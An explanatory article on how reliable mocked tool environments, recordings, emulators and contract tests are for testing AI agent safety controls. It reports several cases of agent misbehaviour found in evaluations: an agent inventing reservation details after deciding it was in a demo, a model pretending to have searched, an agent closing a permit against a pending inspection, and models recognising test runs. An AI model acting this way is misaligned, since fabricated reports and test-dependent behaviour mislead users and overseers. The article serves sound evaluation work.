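# How far mocked tool environments can be trusted when testing agent safety controls

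## What is a mocked tool environment, and what does a passing safety test in it claim?

A mocked tool environment is a set of stand-ins for the services an AI agent uses, such as email, file storage, databases and payment systems. The agent sends requests to the stand-ins and gets realistic replies, but no real account changes. Developers use these environments to measure what an agent can do and to test the controls meant to keep it from doing harm.

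Here, an agent is a language model running in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, writes a request to use one (a tool call), reads the result and picks its next step. In *MCPMark* (2025), a benchmark of tool use, the loop ends when the model responds without a tool call. The harness is the program that carries messages between the model and its tools, and the tool backend is the service that carries out a call. Many agents reach their backends through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that gives different services the same calling interface. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's tools through that interface.

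A safety control is any mechanism that blocks, limits, reviews or records an agent's actions. A permission check determines whether a given agent may access a given resource. Policy rules forbid particular combinations, such as a refund above a set amount, and content filters scan what the agent is about to send. Some systems hold an action until a person approves it. Real products often combine these controls. For example, *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an agent framework that refuses every shell command outside a list of six, with approved exceptions that expire after 30 minutes.

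### One tool call, step by step

A hypothetical office assistant finds and shares company files, and a control blocks it from sharing confidential ones outside the company. An employee asks it to send the pricing plan to Dana, who works for a supplier.

1. The model searches the file store, finds the plan and writes a call to the sharing tool, giving the file's ID, Dana's address and the access level "viewer".
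2. The harness hands the call to the control.
3. The control looks up two facts: whether the file carries a confidential label, and whether Dana's address belongs to the company.
4. If the file is confidential and Dana is an outsider, the control sends a refusal back to the model. Otherwise it forwards the call.
5. The file store adds Dana to the list of people who can open the file and returns a success message.
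6. The harness passes that message to the model, which makes another call or tells the employee that the job is done.

A mock usually replaces the file store at step 5 and leaves the interface unchanged. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of business workflows, puts real and simulated backends behind the same 64 tool interfaces, for services including Slack, Jira and Salesforce. It uses the real backends to collect reference behaviour and runs the models' own workflows on the simulated ones. A mock can also sit on the network connection between the tool and the service. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of agent efficiency, stores and replays responses there.

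The mock can instead replace the whole tool, intercepting the call before it reaches the control at step 2. The control then never runs, so the test can only show what the model attempted.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. The control queries the file store separately, so somebody has to decide whether the label comes from the live service or from the mock, where it is whatever the tester typed in.

### From fixed stub to production

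The crudest mock is a fixed stub, which gives the same reply whatever the agent sends. A stubbed file-sharing tool, for example, would report success even for a file that does not exist. Some handlers (the code that answers tool calls) in *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for tool-calling models, are almost as crude because they record an attempted operation without checking its target. The benchmark's totals across 16,822 cases include 1,602 deleted files and 2,485 sent messages, some of which may be attempts that a real service would have rejected.

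A recording is an improvement because its replies came from the real service. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) let an agent pursue goals on 121 live MCP servers, stored the successful runs and then tested 24 models on replays of them. A call with no recorded counterpart returns an error, so an agent that takes a valid route not in the original run fails, though it might have succeeded on the live servers.

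An emulator is a program that imitates a service and keeps its own state, so a file shared in one call shows up as shared in the next. Li and colleagues built emulators of Gmail, Google Drive and three other office services. *HarnessRisk* (2026), another safety benchmark, gives every run a fresh set of local email, messaging, payment and deployment services, then scores the run partly on the final state of those services.

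A mocked environment that tracks state lets a test detect what an agent actually does. In one scenario from *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), an agent handles building permits. It inspects the records with a simulated tool, which returns that a fire-safety reinspection is still pending. Two turns later, the agent closes the permit anyway. The environment changes the permit's status and flags a forbidden call, which gives evaluators more reliable evidence than the agent's own account.

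In an LLM-simulated tool, a language model composes each response when the tool is called, so nobody has to write the responses in advance. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulated 281 tools from the company Dialpad's production catalogue this way in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*. A model receives the scenario and the tool's schema (the agreed format of its inputs and outputs) and returns a structured reply, so the same tool can return different responses for different customers.

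Testers can run some services on their own machines, often in a container, which is an isolated package that holds a program and everything it needs. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes did this with the code-hosting program GitLab and the publishing program Ghost. However, a container may hold only a connector to a service, not the service itself. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) runs 36 production MCP servers in containers, but those servers are connectors that pass the calls on to live endpoints elsewhere.

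A test tenant is a separate account on the live service that holds only invented data. The nearest published example may be WorkArena, a benchmark of office work that runs on ServiceNow, a real business platform, without modifying it. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a comparison of computer-use benchmarks, calls WorkArena realistic but notes that testers cannot reliably reset it or restore a saved state. REAL-bench simulates websites, which is less realistic, but its self-contained sandbox behaves the same way each time.

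Production is at the far end, with real users and real consequences. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave, then ran the same measurements on ChatGPT traffic after release. They studied the models' behaviour rather than a safety control, but the same method of stating an expected rate and then checking it also applies to controls.

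This order is only a rough guide to how much a test is worth, and one test can fall at several points in it. Baek and colleagues used local mocks for files and databases but real software for GitLab. In the Korean set-up, they also used a real Slack workspace because they judged Slack too hard to reproduce locally.

### Why evaluators use mocks

An agent tested on live systems can delete a customer's real records. Baek and colleagues kept most of their tools local partly to lower the risk of irreversible actions. The problem is more serious for an unreleased model. Williams and colleagues point out that testing such a model on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to forecast.

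Laskar and colleagues give more practical reasons for not testing on live production tools. These tools limit how many requests a client may send, a test could alter real customer data, and many of the tools have no isolated test environment. They also rejected fixed replies because a support workflow depends on the customer's situation, company policy and what has already happened in the conversation.

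Repeatability matters as much to people who compare models. In the benchmark of Kamiński and colleagues, 88% of tasks read live data, so a model's score on the live servers would depend on when it was tested. Liu and colleagues also cite changing service state, along with rate limits and quotas. Mocks also let testers control timestamps. Baek and colleagues set them to fit each scenario's timeline, which a real service would not have allowed.

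Test volume is another reason to mock tools. Jia and colleagues ran 25,728 test episodes of up to four turns each, which allows for roughly 100,000 tool calls. A suite of that size could be slow and expensive to run on a service that charges per call or caps requests by the hour, and developers want to rerun their suites whenever the model or the control changes.

These are good reasons, but evaluators also need to test some of what they remove for convenience. Laskar and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both give rate limits as a reason for mocking. *MCP-Atlas* uses live endpoints to keep rate limits, results split across pages, mismatched data formats and temporary errors, which it describes as conditions that mocks leave out by design. A control that has to look something up before it decides will meet all of these conditions in deployment.

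### What a pass claims

Suppose a tester asks the file-sharing assistant to send a confidential plan to an outside address. Afterwards the outsider is not on the mock file's access list, so the test passes. This result shows only that one agent, with one control and one mock, produced no leak on one occasion. People run the test to support the broader claim that the same request would end the same way on the company's live file store. A false pass is a test that passes on the mock but would fail on the live service, and a false alarm is a test that fails on the mock but would pass on the live service. False alarms waste engineers' time, while a false pass leads people to put a broken control into service believing that it works.

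A pass is also evidence about the control only if the run tested it. The agent may never have found the file, or may have declined the request by itself. Baek and colleagues report a case in which a language model acting as judge credited an agent with protecting sensitive data in GitLab issues that the agent had never opened. A human reviewer held that the run had not tested the agent's ability to redact. The two institutes marked such criteria "not applicable" and counted them. A safety score means little unless the share of untested criteria is reported with it. On the six tasks that the Korean institute designed, one model left 2.5% of safety criteria untested in Singapore's environment, which used mocked or local tools, and 19.1% in Korea's, which used live or local ones. The two set-ups differed in other ways (Singapore's figure leaves out eight runs that hit a limit, for instance),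 so the tools may not explain the gap.

One remedy is to test the agent and the control separately. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends using two sandboxes before giving an agent real tool access. One tests whether the agent attempts unsafe actions, and the other tests whether someone can induce it to bypass the policy layer. For the file-sharing control, a tester can go further and send the forbidden call from a script, without the model.

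Once a test has exercised the control, applying its result to the live service depends on three assumptions: the agent acts as it would in deployment, the mock responds as the live service would, and the control receives the same inputs and has the same effects as it would live.

Agents may not always act in a test as they would in deployment. Williams and colleagues gave a separate instance of GPT-5.2 the full records of that model's runs and asked whether each was a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. This shows that the records contain cues, but not that the agent acts on them. One agent did act on such cues in a study by Baek and colleagues. When a flight-booking site failed to open, it reasoned that it was in a demo environment and began inventing the reservation details. They found that such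 explicit awareness was rare and occurred only in the flight-booking task. A scripted call avoids this problem entirely, but it doesn't measure how often the agent would attempt the call itself.

A mock's fidelity is how closely its responses and state changes match those of the live service. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a benchmark for map assistants, compared live tools with cached or simulated ones on 100 tasks. The results were broadly consistent, though scores on several measures were slightly higher with the cached or simulated tools. *MapSatisfyBench* attributes the higher scores to stored replies being more complete and better formed than real ones.

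A mismatch can also cause much larger errors. Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate in production was 35.2. They estimate that their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold if the test environment had matched production perfectly. They suspect the main cause was a difference in how they sampled the model's responses, so this is evidence about test environments in general more than about mocked tools.

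The assumption about the control itself gets the least attention. The automation company UiPath lets developers switch each tool between simulated and real calls. According to UiPath's *Configuring simulations for agent tools*, simulated runs keep the tool's guardrails, which ensures that simulated behaviour reflects real-world safety conditions. Keeping the control on is necessary, but it guarantees only that the control runs. The control's decisions and their effects can still differ on the live service. The file-sharing control decides by a file's label. The tester labelled every file in the mock, but a plan uploaded to the live store this morning might not have a label yet, and the control has to handle that case somehow. The effect of a blocked call can differ too. In the mock, it means that the outsider cannot open the file. On the live service, the plan might be in a folder that the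 company shared with the supplier last year, so Dana could already read it even though the control correctly blocked the call.

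## What do recordings and contract tests verify, and what do they miss?

Recordings and contract tests come from ordinary software engineering, where developers use stand-ins for much the same reasons as agent evaluators, according to *Exploring Challenges in Test Mocking* (2025), a study of questions developers posted on Stack Overflow. How much a recording helps a safety test depends on which replies it contains and how the replay tool chooses among them.

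### How a recording answers a request

Microsoft's Azure SDK team maintains the libraries that programs use to reach Microsoft's cloud. To avoid paying for cloud services in every test, the team put a small program called a test proxy between the code under test and the cloud. According to Microsoft's *Level up your cloud testing game with the Azure SDK test proxy* (2023), the proxy in record mode forwards each request to the cloud, returns the response and saves the two together. In playback mode, it looks up each request in the saved file and returns the stored response without contacting the cloud.

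The proxy masks secrets, such as database connection strings, before it saves anything. Masking can break a later step. Suppose a search returns a file's ID, and the next request includes that ID in its web address. If the proxy has replaced the ID with a dummy value in one place but not the other, the new request no longer matches the stored one. Azure SDK's *Guide for test proxy troubleshooting* lists "name" and "id" fields among the common causes. A masking rule that replaced every email address with the same dummy would be worse for the file-sharing control described earlier, because the control could no longer distinguish Dana's address from a colleague's.

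Replay tools also differ in what they count as a match. By default, the Azure proxy compares a request's web address and body, so a request that contains the current time never matches, and developers can switch off body matching for that test. A similar tool for the R programming language, vcr, compares only the address and the method (the type of request, such as GET or POST) unless the developer asks for more, according to rOpenSci's *Configure vcr request matching*.

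Suppose the recording contains one request to share a file with a colleague, whose address is in the request body. The agent now tries to share the same file with Dana. The two requests match under vcr's default rule, so the replay returns the stored success. Azure's default rule treats them as different, and the test stops with an error. The tester doesn't learn in either case how the live file store would have responded.

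The tool's settings determine what happens to a request that matches no recording. rOpenSci's *Record modes* recommends a mode called "none" for code that makes potentially dangerous requests, because it guarantees that no new request goes out. Another mode, "new_episodes", sends the unmatched request to the real service and records the answer. This is risky with an agent, because the unmatched request may be the one the control should have stopped. If the control fails and the test uses a production account, Dana actually receives the pricing plan. Even vcr's default mode contacts the real service if the recording file is missing.

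Errors from the replay tool can also look like a working control. If the test checks only that Dana did not gain access, it passes when a recording is missing. The replay tool can also change the type of error. The Azure SDK guide says that a request to a nonexistent address raises one type of error when sent directly and another when sent through the proxy, and it works around this by accepting either. That is fine for a library test, but a control might handle the two errors differently, and the replay would then test the wrong branch of its code.

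### Getting more out of the same recording

Some researchers have built tools that adapt stored replies to new requests. Du, Versteeg and colleagues (2015), in *From Network Traces to System Responses*, grouped recorded requests by type of operation, matched each new request to the nearest group and copied details such as the new request's ID into a stored reply. They reported more than 99% accuracy on four messaging protocols. Versteeg, Grundy and colleagues (2016), in *Opaque Service Virtualisation*, described how the approach was built into a commercial testing product.

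The 99% figure uses a loose definition of accuracy. Du and colleagues counted a generated reply as valid if it belonged to the right type of operation, even if its content differed from the real reply. For example, a reply saying that a directory entry already exists counted as valid even when the real service had replied that it added the entry. With their best settings, generated replies were identical to the real ones in 3,141 of 8,979 cases, or about 35%, and in none of the 1,825 cases from Twitter. Some of the differences were probably harmless, so 35% is a lower bound on how often the replies were right. But a control may depend on a field that the 99% measure ignores, such as whether a lookup returned "allowed" or "denied".

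They also drew their test requests from the same traffic as the recordings, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar requests. Their method doesn't track the service's state either. *Generating Mock Skeletons for Lightweight Web-Service Testing* (2019) makes the same criticism of this family of tools, which base each reply on the incoming request and the recorded traces, not on the service's history. After an agent shares a file, a request for the access list may therefore return the list from before the change.

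### Why agents leave the recorded path

Ordinary code usually makes the same calls for the same input. If a developer changes the code and a request no longer matches the recording, rOpenSci's *Debugging your tests that use vcr* suggests the easy fix of deleting the recording and making a new one.

An agent's requests can vary between runs even when its code hasn't changed. It may search for "pricing plan" in one run and "supplier prices" in the next, or word an email differently each time. A new recording adds one more sequence of requests, but the next run may produce yet another. Suppose each call independently has a 95% chance of matching a stored request. All the calls in a 20-call task would then match only 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20).

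Loosening the matching rule raises that figure but also makes wrong replies more likely, as the example with Dana shows. The losses are also uneven. Testers usually record runs in which the agent behaves well. The live service never receives the forbidden request in those runs, so the recording has no reply to the call that matters most.

### What a contract test proves

A contract test checks that a service still honours an agreed list of requests and expected responses. Pact is the standard tool for this. In Pact's terms, the consumer is the program that sends the requests and the provider is the service that answers them. Pact's *Introduction* describes a consumer-driven process, which runs roughly as follows:

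1. The consumer's developers write a test with an example request and the reply they need. Pact stands in for the provider and gives that reply, and the test checks that the consumer can handle it.
2. Pact saves the request and the reply in a contract.
3. The provider's team uses Pact to send the saved request to the real service and compare the actual reply with the expected one.

A pass on both sides proves that one version of the provider answered these example requests in the agreed form, and that the consumer can use answers in that form. The tests catch a common fault, in which a provider's developers remove a field from a reply without knowing that another program reads it. *Pact Testing*, a guide for British government developers, uses this case to explain why the tests are worth having. Suppose the file store renames its "label" field, and the sharing control treats a file without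 a label as harmless. The control would then let every confidential file through. A contract test that covers the field would fail before the new version went live.

Pact's developers warn that the tool checks the provider's reply but not the side effects of the request. The file store could report success after adding nobody to the access list, or after giving everyone on the internet access, and the contract test would still pass. In *Writing Consumer tests*, they also advise keeping tests as loose as possible while still catching breaking changes, which is sensible for compatibility but leaves many specific values unchecked. The contract test doesn't check the control's own decision either. Microsoft's *Consumer-driven Contract Testing (CDC)* advises developers to test the consumer's internal logic separately.

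Contract testing also needs the provider's cooperation, a serious obstacle for agents that use other companies' services. For example, a company whose agent uses Gmail cannot expect Google to run the company's contracts before each release. Pact's developers advise against using Pact for public APIs (interfaces open to any program) and for providers whose teams do not use it. Pact also depends on testers controlling the provider's data during the check.

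The developers also warn about APIs that pass a request on to another system without checking its contents, and so return the same success message whatever the request contains. They say the contract that matters is then the one between the consumer and the system further down the line. This warning applies to many MCP servers. A server that only connects an agent to a remote service may work this way, and a contract test against it would then reveal little about the remote service.

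### Stubs generated from a specification

Many services publish an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable description of the requests they accept and the replies they return. The tool Prism can turn this description into a working stub. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026), a study of ways to imitate services, notes that such stubs return data of the right type but ignore behaviour such as validation and changes of state. A stubbed file store would return a properly formatted access list, but the agent's actions would not affect whether Dana was on it.

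A passing test against this stub proves that the program can send a request in the documented form and read a documented reply, but not that the service follows its own documentation. Tools such as Dredd test that by comparing the real service with its specification. As Pact's developers point out, this comparison doesn't check whether consumers call the service correctly.

### The MIRAGE study

Zhang measured how often several of these methods give the right answer. The study used three systems of microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. Two are public demonstration shops, Google's Online Boutique and Weaveworks' Sock Shop. Zhang built the third to include awkward behaviour such as expiring payment tokens and conflicting stock updates. The three systems provided 110 test scenarios and 14 caller-dependency pairs, each a program and a service it calls. In each scenario,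 Zhang sent the same calls to the real service and to the mock, then compared the replies.

Zhang scored the replies in two ways. The structural score required the right status code (the number that signals success or a type of error) and the right field names. The stricter score also required values that the real service could have returned. A pattern check and two language-model judges compared the values with the real reply. Both judges were from a different model family than the simulator, and both had to agree.

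Record-and-replay and pattern-mining each passed the stricter test in at most 1% of scenarios. Pattern-mining infers rules from the recordings, including rules about how the service's state changes. Du and colleagues' method reached 7%. Zhang's own method, MIRAGE, has a language model answer each request as it arrives, with the earlier requests in its context. It gave the right values in 93% of scenarios when the model could read the service's source code, and 18% when it could not. The 93% is an average over the 14 pairs, and counting every run equally gives 92%.

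The language model's results depended heavily on what information it had:

| Information given to the model | Right structure | Right values too |
|---|---|---|
| Service's source code, caller's code and traces | 98% | 92% |
| Service's source code only | 97% | 75% |
| Caller's code, traces and one example reply per type of request | 77% | 40% |
| Caller's code and traces | 33% | 18% |
| Traces only | 18% | 7% |

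The traces here summarize which requests were sent and which status codes came back. With source code alone, the structure was almost as good as with all the inputs, but the values were right much less often. Scoring only structure would have missed most of that loss. An earlier version of *MIRAGE* did score only structure, and record-and-replay did much better there. It matched every status code in 62% of scenarios, and both the status codes and the field names in 16%.

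A check on field names alone could accept a wrong answer, because an approval and a refusal can share the same field name. For example, Sock Shop's payment service has a $100 limit, which the scripted shopping sessions behind the recordings never tested. In one scenario the shop charges $100.01. The real service returns a reply with the field "authorised" set to false. The replay matches the request to an earlier successful payment and approves the charge. The model with access to the source code finds the limit and declines the charge.

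An agent test that used the same replay would inherit this error. For example, a control might be meant to stop an agent from splitting a declined payment into several smaller ones. If the payment goes through in the replay, the agent has no reason to split it. The control never has to act, so the test passes without showing whether the control works.

### How far the 1% figure applies

The 1% figure reflects the design of this test and does not generalize to all recordings. Zhang deliberately wrote many scenarios about errors, limits and sequences that the recorded sessions did not contain, so the replay had no recorded reply to return. The traces for two of the three systems also held only information such as status codes, without response bodies. The replay therefore had almost no chance of returning the right values for those systems, which account for about two-thirds of the scenarios.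 A test that repeats recorded requests against complete recordings would score far higher, because nearly every correct reply would already be in the recordings.

Better recordings would probably not have made the method accurate on unfamiliar requests, though. Zhang gave Du and colleagues' method real response bodies, and it still got none of the values right in the scenarios about error handling and rules hidden in the service's code. Zhang did not test whether a much larger collection of complete recordings would narrow the gap. The low figure is a fair warning about what happens when an agent makes requests unlike the recorded ones, but it doesn't measure how often agents make such requests.

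The 93% also calls for caution, because the services were small enough for a model to read their source code and the two public shops were Python copies of the originals. Zhang also ran one of the calling programs through eight complete order scenarios, and its tests passed or failed the same way with the real and simulated services. This is encouraging, but eight matches out of eight are compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to about 31% (at 95% confidence), and the scenarios included no rate limits. The remaining errors included an outdated token lifetime, which could matter to a control that relies on permissions expiring on time.

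Agent developers rarely have the source code of Gmail, Slack or a payment company's servers, so the 18% result is usually closer to their situation. Two stronger models fixed only 11 of the 90 scenarios that failed without source code. Providing one example reply for each type of request helped much more, raising the score to 40%. Many companies publish example replies in their documentation, so 40% may be the fairer estimate for a well-documented service.

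Examples can't supply facts that are stored only in the service. In the earlier version of the study, the model without source code treated a customer account as if it existed, while the real service could not find it. A control that looks up whether Dana is an employee depends on this kind of fact.

### How developers write mocks, and how mocks go stale

Research on mocking in ordinary software tests suggests where wrong replies come from. Earlier studies summarised in *Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests* (2025) found that developers often mock the parts of a program that make testing difficult. Those parts may also be the hardest to imitate. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), a study of mocks written by language models, lists return values, side effects and exception handling as the things a realistic mock has to get right.

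In *Larger Testing*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, Graves describes two ways mocks go wrong. The engineer who writes a mock usually did not write the service it replaces and may misunderstand its behavior. Later, the service's developers may change it without knowing that the mock exists, and nothing alerts the people who rely on the test. A recording avoids the misunderstanding because its replies are real, but it can also become outdated and keep a test passing for years after the live service has changed.

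Coding agents may be making mocks more common. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. They suggest that tests with mocks may be easier to generate automatically but less effective at checking real interactions. They identified mocks by names such as "mock" and "fake" and did not check whether the mocks matched the real code, so the study does not measure how many of these tests were misleading. Still, developers who ask a coding agent to write their safety tests have reason to check what those tests replace with mocks.

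Mocks generated from real use can reproduce production behavior, but not always. *Mimicking Production Behavior with Generated Mocks* (Tiwari, Monperrus and Baudry, 2022) presents a tool that monitors a program in production and generates tests from the data it collects. It produced 294 tests for three Java applications. All of them ran, but only 154 (52.4%) fully recreated the situation seen in production. The tool replaced only parts of the applications themselves, which are easier to observe than another company's servers.

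### What these methods do well

Recordings and contract tests still suit the jobs they were designed for. They are fast. The system that Du and colleagues built answered mainframe requests in about 3 milliseconds, while the real system took 518. Zhang's language model took at least 1.5 seconds per call, and Zhang recommends keeping fixed mocks for predictable interactions where speed matters. Microsoft adopted recordings to cut cloud costs and found they also saved developers from writing each mock by hand.

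Recordings and contract tests are also repeatable and good at catching changes that break existing behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues planted small faults in the code they were testing, and their generated tests were effective at detecting them. The GOV.UK Pay team, which runs the British government's payment service, had found its previous tests resource-intensive. According to *Lessons learnt using contract testing in GOV.UK Pay* (2019), contract tests made the team confident that each new version would work with the services it connects to, but complicated the release process.

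These strengths suit a safety control better than an agent, because the control is often ordinary code that makes the same few lookups every time. If a script sends the forbidden request instead of the agent, the sequence of calls stays fixed, and the tester can replay the service's recorded answers. The most useful recordings are of edge cases, such as a file with no label, an expired permission, or a lookup that times out. An ordinary working session may never produce these cases, so the tester has to trigger each one on the real service at least once.

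## How often do emulators differ from the services they imitate?

An emulator works out each reply from its own code and stored data, so it can answer requests that nobody recorded. The reply is right only if the emulator's developers programmed the same behaviour as the real service. In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators* (International Conference on Software Engineering, 2025), Mazhar, Alam and colleagues compared five cloud services with their emulators and found differences in 94 of 255 APIs (37%). They count each operation a service offers, such as creating a folder or reading a file, as one API.

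The study covered two popular emulators. Azurite is Microsoft's emulator of Azure Storage, which consists of Blob (files), Queue (messages) and Table (simple records). LocalStack, made by a separate company, imitates many services from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the study examined two of them, the file store S3 and the database DynamoDB. A developer can move a program from the cloud to either emulator by changing the address the program connects to. Nine of the ten software projects in the study used emulators in their routine tests.

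### How the comparison worked

The method was differential testing, which means sending the same calls to the mock and to the live service and comparing the responses and the resulting state. Mazhar and colleagues automated it with a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of varied inputs:

1. The fuzzer starts from ordinary values for each call and alters them within the limits of the service's published specification.
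2. It arranges the calls into sequences, so that a call that needs a folder's ID follows the call that creates the folder.
3. It sends each sequence to the emulator and to the cloud, and compares the status codes and any error messages.
4. It also checks stored data before and after the calls, for example by counting the files in a folder.
5. If anything differs, it records the difference and abandons the sequence.

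The researchers ran the fuzzer on each emulator for more than ten hours, until it stopped finding new discrepancies. They then reproduced each discrepancy and traced its cause in the emulator's source code.

The fuzzer made its calls through SDKs, the providers' own libraries, as most programs do. SDKs reject some faulty calls before sending them, so the fuzzer missed differences that raw web requests would have revealed. Most programs never encounter these differences, but an agent whose tools let it write its own web requests could.

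A fuzzer can show that an emulated API differs from the real one for some inputs, but not whether the difference affects ordinary tests. The researchers therefore also ran the test suites of ten open-source projects, with 893 tests that call cloud services, on both the emulators and the cloud.

### What the fuzzer found

| Emulator | Service | Share of APIs that differed | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
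| LocalStack | DynamoDB | 51% | 27 of 53 |
| Azurite | Blob | 43% | 31 of 72 |
| LocalStack | S3 | 34% | 33 of 97 |
| Azurite | Queue | 11% | 2 of 18 |
| Azurite | Table | 7% | 1 of 15 |
| Both | All five | 37% | 94 of 255 |

The 37% is the share of APIs for which at least one call exposed a difference. Many differences appear only with particular values, so the figure is not the chance that a given call goes wrong.

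The emulators' makers had certified 37 of the 94 APIs as supported. LocalStack uses five methods to certify an API, and 22 of its 60 differing APIs had passed all five. A tester who uses only "supported" calls will therefore still encounter discrepancies.

The 94 APIs produced 98 discrepancies. The researchers put 35 of them under "deployment safety", which *Understanding and Improving the Fidelity of Local Developer Testing for Cloud-based Software* (Mazhar, 2024), the thesis behind the paper, defines as calls that succeed on the emulator and fail on the cloud. These can cause false passes. The term refers here to code that breaks after release, not to harmful behaviour by an AI system. Another 45 discrepancies are calls that fail on the emulator and succeed on the cloud, which can cause false alarms. The remaining 18 make debugging harder, typically because the emulator and the cloud return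 different errors for the same bad request.

### Permissions, hidden state and slow deletion

Azure and AWS refuse unauthorised requests for private resources or sensitive operations. The emulators often accepted these requests, and such cases made up 8% of the discrepancies. One such operation, PutBucketAcl, changes who can access a storage area in S3. The providers' documentation states in prose that these calls need authorisation, but the machine-readable specifications that the emulators' developers use to generate part of their code omit the rule.

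When an emulator allows a request that the real service would refuse, the effect on a test depends on what the tester expects. If the tester expects the agent to complete a task, but its account lacks a permission the task requires, the test passes on the emulator even though the task would fail on the real service (a false pass). If the tester expects the service to refuse the agent's request, the test fails on the emulator even though the real service would have refused it (a false alarm). In both cases, the emulator's result is weak evidence about a safety control that relies on the service's own permissions.

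Seven of the 98 discrepancies appeared only in the stored data, not in the responses. For example, when a program asks to restore a deleted Blob container (a top-level folder), both Azure and Azurite report success, but Azure restores the old container with its contents, while Azurite creates a new, empty one. A test that reads only the response would pass on both. Catching these cases required separate state checks for each service. In another 44 discrepancies, both the response and the stored data differed, so just over half of the 98 left the emulator and the cloud with different data.

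Azurite deletes a container before it replies to the request, while Azure replies once it has accepted the request and finishes the deletion later, after a delay that depends on how much there is to delete. A program that deletes a container and immediately creates another with the same name succeeds on Azurite, but can get an error on Azure because the old container still exists. Reading a container straight after deleting it always returns "not found" on Azurite, but may return either the container or an error on Azure. The DurableTask project has a test that recreates a deleted container, and it always passes on Azurite and fails on Azure.

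### Why false passes dominate in real test suites

The fuzzer found more potential false alarms than false passes, 45 to 35. In the projects' own tests, the balance was completely different:

| Project | Tests that call the cloud | Results that changed | False passes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DurableTask | 101 | 79 | 79 | 0 |
| Alpakka | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Orleans | 247 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
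| ServiceStack | 187 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Streamstone | 75 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five other projects | 274 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 893 | 100 | 96 | 4 |

(The thesis prints a total of 98 false passes, but its rows also add up to 96.)

About a third of the 98 discrepancies the fuzzer found, including 74% of those in DynamoDB, arose because the emulator lacked a feature. For example, creating a DynamoDB backup works on AWS but returns an error on LocalStack. The fuzzer tries every API, so it counts all of these gaps. Real projects use far fewer APIs. The tests in the ten projects never called 62 of the 105 Azure APIs, and emulator developers tend to implement popular calls first.

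There is probably also a selection effect. Developers who test on an emulator notice a false alarm and rewrite the test or run it in the cloud instead, but nothing draws their attention to a false pass, so it stays in the suite. The tests in the study all passed in their default set-up, which suggests that the projects' developers had already removed most of the false alarms. Safety tests written and debugged against a mock would be selected in the same way.

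Much of the imbalance comes from DurableTask, which supplied 79 of the 96 false passes. Of those, 75 would disappear if seven Azure APIs behaved the same in the emulator and the real service, so the 79 are not independent failures. Without DurableTask, the share of tests with a changed result falls from 11% (100 of 893) to under 3% (21 of 792), and false passes still lead by 17 to 4. Removing Alpakka as well leaves 8 to 4, which is too few to say much about the ratio.

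Half the projects had no changes, while in one project every cloud test changed. Each project's rate of change depended on which calls its tests made and with what values, so a team can't infer its own rate from the average.

### Where the discrepancies come from

Mazhar and colleagues attribute 45 of the 98 discrepancies to faulty or missing code, mostly missing features in the emulators. Another 32 come from incomplete specifications, and 21 involve behaviour that the specifications do not cover. Azure Blob's specification, for instance, gives limits for only 63 of 107 parameters. It also omits Azure's requirement that the ID of a lease (a temporary lock on a file) have a particular format, and Azurite does not check the format.

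Eleven of the S3 discrepancies came from requests about things that do not exist. For example, when a program requests the access policy of a storage area that has none, S3 returns "not found", while LocalStack returns success and an empty policy.

More than half of the discrepancies could therefore remain even in an emulator that followed its specification perfectly. The open-source AWS emulator fakecloud advertises "100% conformance" for the services it implements, based on more than 59,000 generated tests. Those tests check it against AWS's machine-readable specifications, so they can't detect a rule that the specifications omit. Its developers also run tests from Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud resources, and report that these catch errors that SDK tests miss.

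In two cases the cloud service was at fault, not the emulator. In one, a request to lock an Azure file for far longer than the permitted 60 seconds caused an internal server error on Azure, whereas the emulator Azurite correctly rejected it. Even so, a test on Azurite would not reproduce what the program will encounter in production.

### Hybrid testing

The developers of two of the projects told Mazhar and colleagues that they always run tests on the real cloud if those tests use an API known to differ. The researchers built a tool, ET, that automates this kind of choice. It runs every test on the emulator first and logs the calls. It then decides whether to throw the result away and repeat the test on the cloud, following one of three policies:

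- **API list:** ET repeats a test if it used any API on a list of those known to differ.
- **Sequence record:** ET keeps a record of call sequences that have already produced matching responses on both sides. It repeats any test whose sequence is not in the record.
- **Combined:** ET repeats a test only if it used a listed API and its sequence is not in the record.

The researchers tried ET on five successive versions of five projects and measured how many cloud calls it saved compared with running every test on the cloud:

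| Project | Cloud calls per run | API list | Sequence record | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orleans | 117,905 | 29.4% | 0.4% | 29.6% |
| DurableTask | 79,654 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IdentityAzureTable | 9,860 | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Insights | 5,249 | 4.3% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Streamstone | 590 | 0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

The combined policy saves an average of 55% of calls per project, but only about 22% of all calls, because the two largest suites save the least. Every DurableTask test uses at least one API that differs, so the list rules out none of them. The sequence record does badly where tests make many calls whose order changes from run to run, and would probably do badly with agents for the same reason.

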